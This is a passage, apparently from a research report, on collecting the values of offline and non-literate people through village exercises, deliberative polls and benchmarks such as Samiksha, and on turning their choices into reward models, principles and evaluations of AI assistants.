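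Scoring in private before the discussion deals more directly with social pressure. Each person goes behind a screen and drops a seed into one of two tins, one for telling the husband, Yusuf, and one for keeping Halima's secret. After the discussion, everyone votes in the tins again, and then by raising a hand. Suppose 40 per cent favour telling Yusuf in the first private vote, 45 per cent in the second, and 80 per cent in the show of hands. The discussion raised private support for telling him by 5 points, and voting in public added another 35. A team that only counted hands would report a large majority for telling him.

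Results from different villages are also hard to compare if each village uses its own categories. In one of the Malawian studies, villagers in Chikadza described 77 per cent of their households as poor, while those in Kasalika described only 10 per cent that way. But Kasalika had five other categories, including "the very, very poor". For the next study, field teams followed the same manual, and Barahona and Levy gave every village the same definitions, based on how long a household's food lasted after the harvest. By this measure, 32 per cent of households were extremely short of food.

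In each village, three groups then went through the household cards separately and judged which households deserved a free pack of seed and fertilizer. The groups were the committee that had chosen who got packs, villagers who had received one, and villagers who had not. Across all the villages, the committees judged 68 per cent of households deserving, the recipients 64 per cent and the non-recipients 67 per cent. In the village of Makuta, however, the figures were 78, 41 and 100 per cent. The committees' figures ranged from 32 to 100 per cent between villages, so their average has a margin of error of about 10 points, even though they judged more than a thousand households.

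Barahona and Levy accept volunteers for these groups because they report things that the whole village knows. They acknowledge that this would not work if volunteers gave information about themselves and the researchers treated it as representative. A person's opinion of an AI assistant is information about that person, so a team that wants to measure such opinions should invite people by drawing household cards at random.

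### Deliberative polls in Uganda and Ghana

Villagers who score a farming assistant in one afternoon have to rely mostly on what they already know. A deliberative poll gives participants more information. Organizers interview a random sample of people, brief them, and have them discuss the options in small groups and question experts. The organizers then repeat the interview in private.

*Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes the continent's first two deliberative polls, held in 2014 in Bududa and Butaleja, two Ugandan farming districts prone to floods and landslides. The researchers chose households at random and then one person in each. About 90 per cent of those they approached completed the first interview and two days of discussion, helped by a payment, money for travel and support from local leaders. Interviewers asked the questions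 aloud, and videos replaced written briefings. About two-thirds of participants had no more than primary schooling, but Fishkin and colleagues don't report how many could read. The sample also overrepresented men.

Participants rated 36 proposals before and after the discussions. In each district, 11 ratings changed significantly, when chance alone would produce about two. In Butaleja, the share who rated text-message flood warnings as important fell from 60 to 42 per cent, while the share for sirens rose from 79 to 92 per cent. Fishkin and colleagues think this was because phones often lack power or a signal. People might overlook such problems when an interviewer first asks them about a phone-based health assistant.

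The researchers also checked for two common distortions in group discussion, drift towards extremes and domination by men. Groups moved away from the middle of the scale in only 54 per cent of cases in Bududa and 51 per cent in Butaleja, about what chance would produce. They moved towards the men's initial position in only 21 and 25 per cent of cases respectively, so men did not seem to impose their views. But these last two figures are oddly low, because movement unrelated to sex should give about 50 per cent. A general rise in ratings after the briefing might explain them, in which case the test is weak evidence about who influenced whom.

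Discussion can also make group members' answers more alike. The 201 participants in Bududa talked in 14 groups. If the intracluster correlation after discussion was 0.1, their answers were only as informative as those of about 86 independent people.

*Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of the same method in Tamale, a city in northern Ghana, in January 2015. Of the 243 people interviewed, 208 came to the two-day event, where each day began with a 15-minute video. Ratings changed significantly for 28 of 40 proposals on water, hygiene and food. But 39 of the 40 ratings rose, and the average rise was 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. The study had no control group, so participants may have become keener on everything after two days of attention, or wanted to please their hosts.

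Changes in the order of the proposals are therefore more informative. For example, composting and other organic farming methods rose from 17th to 7th place. One question posed a trade-off between growing more vegetables with waste water from toilets and growing fewer with clean water. Participants strongly favoured clean water at the start (9.04 out of 10) and even more strongly at the end (9.53). An alignment team should ask mostly trade-off questions, since people can easily rate every good quality in an assistant as important.

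Moderators can also sway the result. Fishkin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which discussion leaders strongly influenced what people concluded. They attribute this partly to the leaders' freedom to argue for their own opinions, which deliberative polls forbid. That is plausible, but the Ugandan polls did not test it, because none of their moderators had that freedom. A team can at least assign moderators to groups at random, as it would interviewers, and check whether some consistently get different results.

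### Prajateerpu and the charge of steering

Organizers can influence a group before anyone speaks by choosing its members, options and experts. Critics said this happened with Prajateerpu (Telugu for "people's verdict"), a citizens' jury held in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in 2001. IIED, one of the British research institutes that organized the jury, reports in *The people's vision* that most of the 19 jurors were Dalit (from the lowest castes) or indigenous farmers. *Real-World Examples*, a short case study, adds that many could not read or write.

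The jurors considered three futures for farming, which centred on modern chemicals, fair-trade exports and local self-sufficiency. Over four days they questioned 13 witnesses, including state officials and people from biotechnology companies. They concluded that genetically modified crops would do little to reduce malnutrition.

This was awkward for the British government, a major funder of the state's development plans. Critics attacked the jury's methods, and the publishers temporarily withdrew the report. A writer for GMWatch (2002), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, called the withdrawal censorship.

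The organizers were clearly not neutral. *Prajateerpu* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002) lists a local coalition "in defence of diversity" among them. On the eve of the hearings, Wakeford announced in a dispatch, *Indian Farmers Vs Globalised Capital* (GMWatch), that farmers would put the World Bank's and British government's plans on trial. But the jurors also heard from supporters of the technology, and a panel chaired by a retired Indian Supreme Court judge oversaw the hearings.

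The organizers' sympathies may have influenced the verdict, but with a single hand-picked jury, nobody can tell how much came from the evidence and how much from its presentation. A fairer test would use two juries drawn at random from the same list, with supporters of the crops choosing the witnesses for one and opponents for the other. An AI developer that briefs villagers on its own product has a similar conflict of interest, so it should have a critic write half of the briefing.

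### The Global Assembly and deliberation about AI

The Global Assembly of 2021 was an attempt at a citizens' assembly on climate change for the whole world. Its organizers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places. Local organizations found several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in sex, age, region and education. The members met online for several weeks. Local hosts provided a device and an internet connection, and interpreted for those who needed it.

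An online assembly can include people who aren't already online. But a member who can't read and speaks only a local language relies on the host to interpret nearly everything she hears and says. The host's summary could sway her opinion or misreport it, so organizers should record both languages and have another interpreter check a sample of the recordings.

No deliberation about AI in a low-income country seems to have set out to include offline people. In 2024, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI agents with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, but it took place online. The Ugandan format would probably work well for deliberating about a spoken assistant. Participants could hear the assistant handle several cases, listen to a supporter and a critic, and discuss what it should have said. The organizers would have to explain AI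 without suggesting the answers, and the format's two days would leave plenty of time to check what people have understood.

### Why a group's verdict is not the sum of private ones

Groups can reveal things that individual interviews tend to miss. When researchers in Malawi asked groups to choose which households should get help, people in nearly every village resisted, because singling out some households went against their belief in equality. They agreed only when the researchers said it was just a game. Someone alone with an interviewer might have named the poorest neighbours without mentioning this belief. Chambers points out that people in a group exercise can also see and correct what others have put down.

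Discussion sometimes improves decisions. In *Participation improves collective decisions (when it involves deliberation)*, Grillos reports an experiment with 570 people in Nairobi, whose groups worked at a task to earn money for a shared fund. The groups did better when participation included discussion. Their success could be measured in money, but there is no such measure for questions about secrecy between husbands and wives.

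A group can also reach a verdict that most of its members reject, even if everyone is honest and nobody dominates. Suppose a village agrees that the machine should tell Yusuf only if husbands have a right to know and telling him would not put Halima in danger. It has three groups of equal size:

| Group | Husbands have a right to know | Telling is safe for Halima | The machine should tell |
|---|---|---|---|
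| Older men | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Younger men | Yes | No | No |
| Women | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the village votes on each reason separately, two-thirds will accept each one, and the village will conclude that the machine should tell him. If it votes directly on whether the machine should tell him, two-thirds will say no. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The facilitator should therefore record people's votes on the reasons as well as on the conclusion, and point out any conflict while the group is still together.

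Public and private answers can also differ because they are about different things. A village may say in a meeting that wives should hide nothing from their husbands, while most people vote in the tins for keeping Halima's secret. The public answer is still evidence of what people can safely say in front of their neighbours. If an assistant answered Yusuf with a speech about wives' right to privacy, it would break that norm and might make him suspicious. It could keep Halima's secret without openly challenging the norm by saying that it never repeats what anyone asks.

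## Turning field answers into a training or evaluation target

A team may finish its fieldwork with thousands of recorded choices, the reasons people gave for them, and scores from village exercises. A developer can train a reward model on the choices, turn the reasons into written principles, or test finished models against either. Any of these can still leave the model behaving much as it did before.

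### Included but outvoted

Suppose 70 per cent of connected people and 30 per cent of offline people prefer response A to response B. If all the training data comes from connected people, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in favour of A. The developer then adds offline people until they supply 30 per cent of the comparisons, which is more than their share of the world's population. Overall support for A becomes

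0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

and the gap falls to ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. It has shrunk by more than half, but A still wins. For B to win, offline people would have to supply more than half of the comparisons.

How much the smaller gap changes the model's behaviour depends on the training. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula. If a model gives A and B equally often before training, then afterwards

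chance of giving A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / β))

where β (beta) controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 1, the model gives A 58 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, it gives A 96 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent if nobody had asked offline people at all. Most users would never notice the difference.

Few developers would get close to 30 per cent. If a company has 950,000 comparisons from online raters and adds 50,000 from villages, the gap falls only from 0.85 to 0.75. The company could give each village comparison more weight, as survey analysts do, but A stays ahead even with a perfectly proportional sample.

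Being outvoted matters most when the minority bears the consequences, such as when people with their own phones outvote people who share one on what an assistant may reveal on a shared phone.

### Other ways to combine groups

Suppose a mother asks an assistant about her child's fever. Response A lists the possible causes, B tells her to go to the clinic, and C asks about the symptoms before giving advice. Each group has its own reward model, which gives these invented scores:

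| Response | Connected people (70%) | Offline people (30%) | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: list causes | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| B: go to the clinic | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: ask first | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a developer picks the response with the highest average score, A wins narrowly. A max-min rule, which maximizes the worst-off group's score, selects C. If the developer uses each group's reward model separately, connected people get A and offline people get B. If each group can veto any response it scores below 1, only C is left.

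Shirali and his co-authors argue for maximizing the average strength of people's preferences, but show that ordinary training on pooled choices doesn't do this. With enough data, it ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives raters happened to see. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The average favours long and short summaries equally, but pooled training favours medium ones. The researchers consider that result a fault, though some people might call it a fair compromise.

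The winner can change with the mix of alternatives, even with unlimited data, and this result is harder to defend. The researchers tested this on a US survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider an electric car for their next vehicle. The ranking that pooled training would produce put "not too likely" first, while the average put "not at all likely" first. A modest change in the mix of alternatives changed the winner of the pooled ranking.

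To estimate the average, the developer must know something about who chose what. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average from anonymous comparisons. Even two choices from the same person help, because they show how much people differ, which the researchers use to correct the training. A field team should therefore keep a code that links each person's choices and record which group the person belongs to. Estimating the average also means treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so people who lose track of a spoken question will seem to care less than they do.

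**Max-min** protects small groups, but it needs scores that can be compared between groups, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide them. Adding 10 to all three of the offline group's scores wouldn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted choices would stay the same. But the lower group score for each response would then be 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, and the rule would choose A instead of C. Shirali and colleagues rule out max-min for essentially this reason. A team could try to set a common zero by also asking people to compare each response with the assistant saying nothing, although silence may be worse for some people than for others.

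In the 70:30 example, giving everyone A pleases 58 per cent of all people but only 30 per cent of offline people. Training a separate reward model for each group would let the system give A to connected people and B to offline people, which pleases 70 per cent of each group. But the system has to identify which group a caller belongs to. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, the overall figure falls back to 58 per cent, though offline people are still better off than if everyone got A. Each extra reward model also costs money to train and store. And separate models can't settle a dispute between two people on the same phone, such as Halima and Yusuf.

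**Answers that depend on context.** One model can also learn to behave differently in different situations, for example by never repeating a user's questions on a shared phone. This is safer than guessing what someone values from their accent, because the assistant can ask whether anyone else uses the phone. The approach works only if the team varied such details in its interviews to learn which ones change people's verdicts.

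**Vetoes** suit a few serious matters on which a group would bear most of the harm. They require somebody who can legitimately speak for the group, and a village's older men might not be able to speak for its wives. Like other absolute rules, a veto works better as a written principle or a test that a model must pass than as a high score.

### How much data each use needs

There is no fixed minimum number of choices for training a reward model. For scale, Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, trained a fairly small language model directly on 50,000 choices by 5,000 simulated people, who each responded to ten everyday problems. Collecting as many choices in villages would take 5,000 home interviews with ten spoken pairs in each. The table is based on an assumed cost of about $30 per home interview, compared with $10 per live call.

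| Use | Interviews | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model | 5,000 | $150,000 |
| Writing principles | 60 to draft them and 1,000 to check support | $32,000 |
| Evaluating finished models | 1,000 | $30,000 |

The choices would still cover only a narrow set of problems, and the developer would probably mix them with far more data from elsewhere when training the reward model.

Interviews can influence many more responses when they are turned into a principle. If a few dozen conversations lead to the rule "never repeat to one user of a phone what another has asked", the developer can apply it to questions about farming and debt as well as contraception. But the developer has to interpret the rule and decide what happens when it conflicts with other rules.

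For an evaluation, the team could prepare 50 cases and have 1,000 people judge ten each, so that each case gets 200 verdicts. If those verdicts came from 50 villages, four from each, and the intracluster correlation was 0.1, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify the cases on which people clearly agree. The team could then count how often a model does what most people wanted. A model that did so in 40 of the 50 cases would score 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the team could use the test to detect a bad model but not to rank two similar ones.

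Evaluation is the most practical use for a small, expensive sample. The developer or an outside group can report the villagers' result separately, so it isn't diluted by a million other answers. The same cases can test next year's models. If someone withdraws, the team can delete her verdicts and recalculate the score, which is much easier than removing her influence from a trained model. But a test changes nothing unless a developer acts on the result. Somebody also has to judge each new model's responses, and returning to the villages every time would be expensive. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and a large project in India has tested how well that works.

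### How Samiksha chose its topics, questions and criteria

Samiksha is a joint project of Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes its pilot, which took place between June and August 2025 and covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

The researchers first asked five civil-society groups that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots, what people want to know and what makes an answer good or bad. *Jhilmil*, the Collective Intelligence Project's page about the plan for the pilot, explains that such groups often know both the subject and the community. The researchers used their interview notes to draw up eight themes, including reproductive health and care for older relatives, and wrote example questions for each. In one, a woman wants to change gynaecologist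 because hers "tells my mother everything".

Fifteen paid data workers, five per language, then wrote 810 questions. Many were about family as much as medicine. One was whether to believe the older women at home, who said to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth, or the hospital doctors, who prevented it. The researchers' examples also influenced the workers' questions. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

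The workers also adapted 780 questions from real chatbot logs, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation. Hamna and colleagues acknowledge that invented questions tend to be less urgent than real ones.

The civil-society groups wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details before answering, use familiar language and take account of a person's family. But one group would accept a reassuring answer that was slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

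The marking scheme left out much of this. Each test consisted of one question and one answer, so the researchers reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. No criterion specifically covered attention to family, and a response that asked for details before giving advice might well have lost marks for completeness. A team that wants to test values has to check that its test format can measure them.

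In *Samiksha*, the much larger full version, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues consulted 14 civil-society groups and collected 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. They tested 17 models, using about 150,000 human assessments and more than a million automated ones. Data workers had found it hard to judge medical accuracy in the pilot, so the researchers now asked them whether they would trust the answer. They also asked whether the answer showed an understanding of the workers' local context.

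The local-context question revealed problems that a translated test could easily have missed. Some models answered Bengali speakers in India as if they lived in Bangladesh, pointing them to payment apps and labour laws from the wrong country. In later workshops, health experts warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people might use them as a reason to delay. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said the models kept recommending technology courses when many young people there wanted to train for beauty and spa work.

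The workers also compared pairs of answers. In 24 per cent of comparisons they said both were bad, which forcing them to pick the better answer would have hidden. The share was highest in health.

### Whether Samiksha reached offline or non-literate people

The pilot's data workers were neither offline nor non-literate. All 15 were between 19 and 36 years old and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education.

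The full version probably did not include non-literate people among its data workers either. Workers had to read answers of up to 400 words and choose from written options, and Karya's work generally requires a smartphone. In the pilot, workers were asked to explain every mark aloud, but they found this difficult and slow, so the full version kept spoken explanations only for the question about local context.

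Offline people may have had some indirect influence, since many of the civil-society groups work with rural and low-income communities. But a health organization's account of what village women ask is secondhand, and the groups' own representatives told the researchers that their observations were no substitute for asking users.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of what such groups can contribute. A woman tells a chatbot that her husband sometimes hits her, that she doesn't want him jailed, and that she wants to be safe. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the law on domestic violence. A better reply, which draws on the experience of helpline counsellors, offers her a confidential number to call in her own language. But the example doesn't show what a woman without a phone of her own would want.

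To include non-literate people, Samiksha would need shorter spoken answers and interviewers to play them. It could keep the same civil-society groups, themes and languages, and have the new participants judge answers to some of the existing questions. Comparing their judgments with the data workers' would show how much the project has missed by leaving non-literate people out.

### Where human and model judges disagreed

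In the pilot, two language models also marked the answers. They gave nearly everything high marks, while people used more of the scale. The models' marks correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human marks. That gap alone doesn't prove the models were wrong, because people may also disagree with one another, and if they do, no judge can match them all.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used older data to separate these explanations. It came from Pariksha, Samiksha's forerunner, and included 1,182 answers that three people had each marked independently. This allowed the researchers to compare agreement between people with agreement between people and models:

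| What they judged | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented information | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the models' shared view differed from people's. Adding more models to the panel therefore doesn't help, because it moves the average towards the models' view. On the third criterion, which had requirements that a judge could check, models agreed with people 88 per cent as much as people did with each other.

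This suggests a way to reuse villagers' verdicts without visiting them again. Villagers decide what respect requires in each case, and the team writes that down as a question a model judge can check, such as "Does this response tell Yusuf what Halima asked?" This gives the judge less room to substitute its own values than asking "Is this response respectful?" Nobody in these studies tried this with non-literate people, so the team should still have local speakers check a random sample of the model's marks.

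In the full version, people and model judges also ranked the tested systems differently. Bhat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.27, which means that people and model judges agreed on the order of two randomly chosen systems about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Model judges and people disagreed most about GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Model judges ranked it first, while people who scored answers one at a time ranked it last of 14. Bhat and colleagues call this a paradox and suspect that model judges favour something in its style. But when people compared two answers side by side, they ranked GPT-5 second. The method of judging seems to have affected its rank at least as much as whether people or models did the judging.

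The marking scheme may explain part of this. For both content and language, an answer lost one point for one kind of fault and two points for two or more, whatever its strengths. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon, which gave people plenty to object to, but they may still have found them more useful than the alternative. A developer that trained a model to earn high marks would probably get short, faultless answers, while one that trained on the same community's side-by-side choices might get something closer to GPT-5.

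Showing the judges some human ratings as examples moved the worst judge's ranking of the systems much closer to the human ranking, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in the new automated ranking. But the gains on single answers were small. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models on human ratings from the pilot, and the models' average correlation with people's ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Training mostly taught them to use as much of the rating scale as people do. Averages over thousands of answers can put systems in roughly the right order even if most individual ratings are inaccurate, so a model judge may be acceptable for comparing systems but not for deciding whether one response about contraception is safe.

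### From Pariksha to Anthropic's models

Pariksha had already shown that large evaluations in Indian languages were feasible. According to its project page, *PARIKSHA*, it used 90,000 human evaluations to compare 29 models in ten languages. The nonprofit Karya says in *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* that it completed a very large evaluation for Microsoft Research, probably this one, within three weeks. The workers read and judged chatbot answers on a phone, so even rural workers can't represent Indians who are unable to read, although the project page says that the workers "represent the average Indian".

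Karya has also recruited 20,000 low-income women in eight Indian states to help identify gender bias in six languages. Their work produced more than 15,000 sentences, which Karya plans to turn into a test for language models. Identifying gender bias is closer to judging values than checking grammar or completeness is, but these women too worked on Karya's platform.

The clearest link to a major developer is a partnership with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project that Anthropic (2026) announced in February. With help from Indian nonprofits, they are developing evaluations in areas such as agriculture and law. Anthropic says the work "will inform how we improve future models" and that it plans to publish the evaluations. It also says that better training data in ten Indian languages has already improved its models, but this concerns how well the models use those languages, not whose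 values they follow.

None of these accounts identifies a released model whose behaviour changed because of values collected from offline people. The effect of such answers is better documented at GiveWell, which revised its moral weights after the survey in Ghana and Kenya. A developer could provide the missing evidence by publishing a model's responses to the same cases before and after using the villagers' answers, along with the changes the developer considered and rejected.

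### Simulated villagers

A developer that can't afford interviews might ask a language model to answer as villagers would, but the simulated population can be very different from a real village. Berber and Oğuztüzün's experiment used 5,000 simulated "villagers". The researchers gave each one an age, sex, education, income and personality, based mainly on US Census figures and psychological studies, and a home from a database of US cities. The simulated villagers rated everyday worries about money and relationships, and their choices between responses served as training data.

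After training, a model judge estimated how much better the new responses suited each villager. On a scale from 0 to 1, villagers with relationship problems gained 0.075 points less than those with money problems. More educated villagers gained more, but the estimated effect was only 0.0008 points, about a hundredth as large. With so many simulated answers, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

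The same language model generated the data, underwent the training and acted as the judge, so the results may reflect its assumptions about educated people. Berber and Oğuztüzün found the same pattern when they varied the judge's instructions, but they did not compare the simulated villagers with real people, which they say future work should do. Their method is useful for checking whether a training procedure treats simulated groups differently, but it provides no evidence of what any real group wants.

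Simulation is likely to be least accurate for non-literate people, whom this kind of project most needs to reach, because a language model learns about people largely from text and they don't write any. The model has to rely on what officials, charities and journalists write about them, and fill the gaps with the views of people who do write.

In the 70:30 example, 30 per cent of offline people prefer A. Suppose the model's estimate is three-quarters of the way towards the connected people's figure, so 60 per cent of its simulated offline people prefer A. If these simulated people supply 30 per cent of the training data, overall support for A will be 67 per cent and the gap will be 0.71, compared with 0.32 if real offline people had supplied that share. The developer could say that offline people make up 30 per cent of its data, even though the simulation has removed most of their disagreement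 with connected people. Simulating more offline people would make the 60 per cent figure look more precise without correcting it.

Samiksha, which used models to stand in for human judges, offers mixed, indirect evidence on whether errors grow as text becomes scarcer. In English, the model judges' average marks were within half a point of each other more than 98 per cent of the time. For one pair of judges, this fell to 86 per cent in Assamese, which has the least text of the 11 languages. But agreement between models is weak evidence of agreement with people, and one of the sharpest differences between people and models was in Hindi, which has far more text than Assamese. The models ranked GPT-5 first in Hindi, while people ranked it eighth. All 11 are also established written languages, so the comparison can't show what happens with a language like Gormati.

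Simulated answers can still add something to real ones if they predict them well. The analyst has the model predict everyone's answers, measures how far it was off for the people the team interviewed, and corrects the overall estimate. If r is the correlation between predicted and real answers, this makes the interviews worth at most

effective sample = interviews / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.7, 1,000 interviews would be as informative as about 1,960. With 0.13, the correlation between human and model marks in Samiksha's pilot, they would be as informative as about 1,017, so the team would learn more from 20 extra interviews than from any number of simulated villagers.

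The team can estimate r for its own questions by having the model predict the first 200 people's answers without access to them. The team should estimate r separately for women, older people and those who never went to school, because the overall correlation could be high even if the correlation for one of these groups is low. Even if its predictions are bad, the model can help prepare the survey by suggesting cases that the designers overlooked or finding questions with two possible meanings. Interviewers can then try those questions on people.
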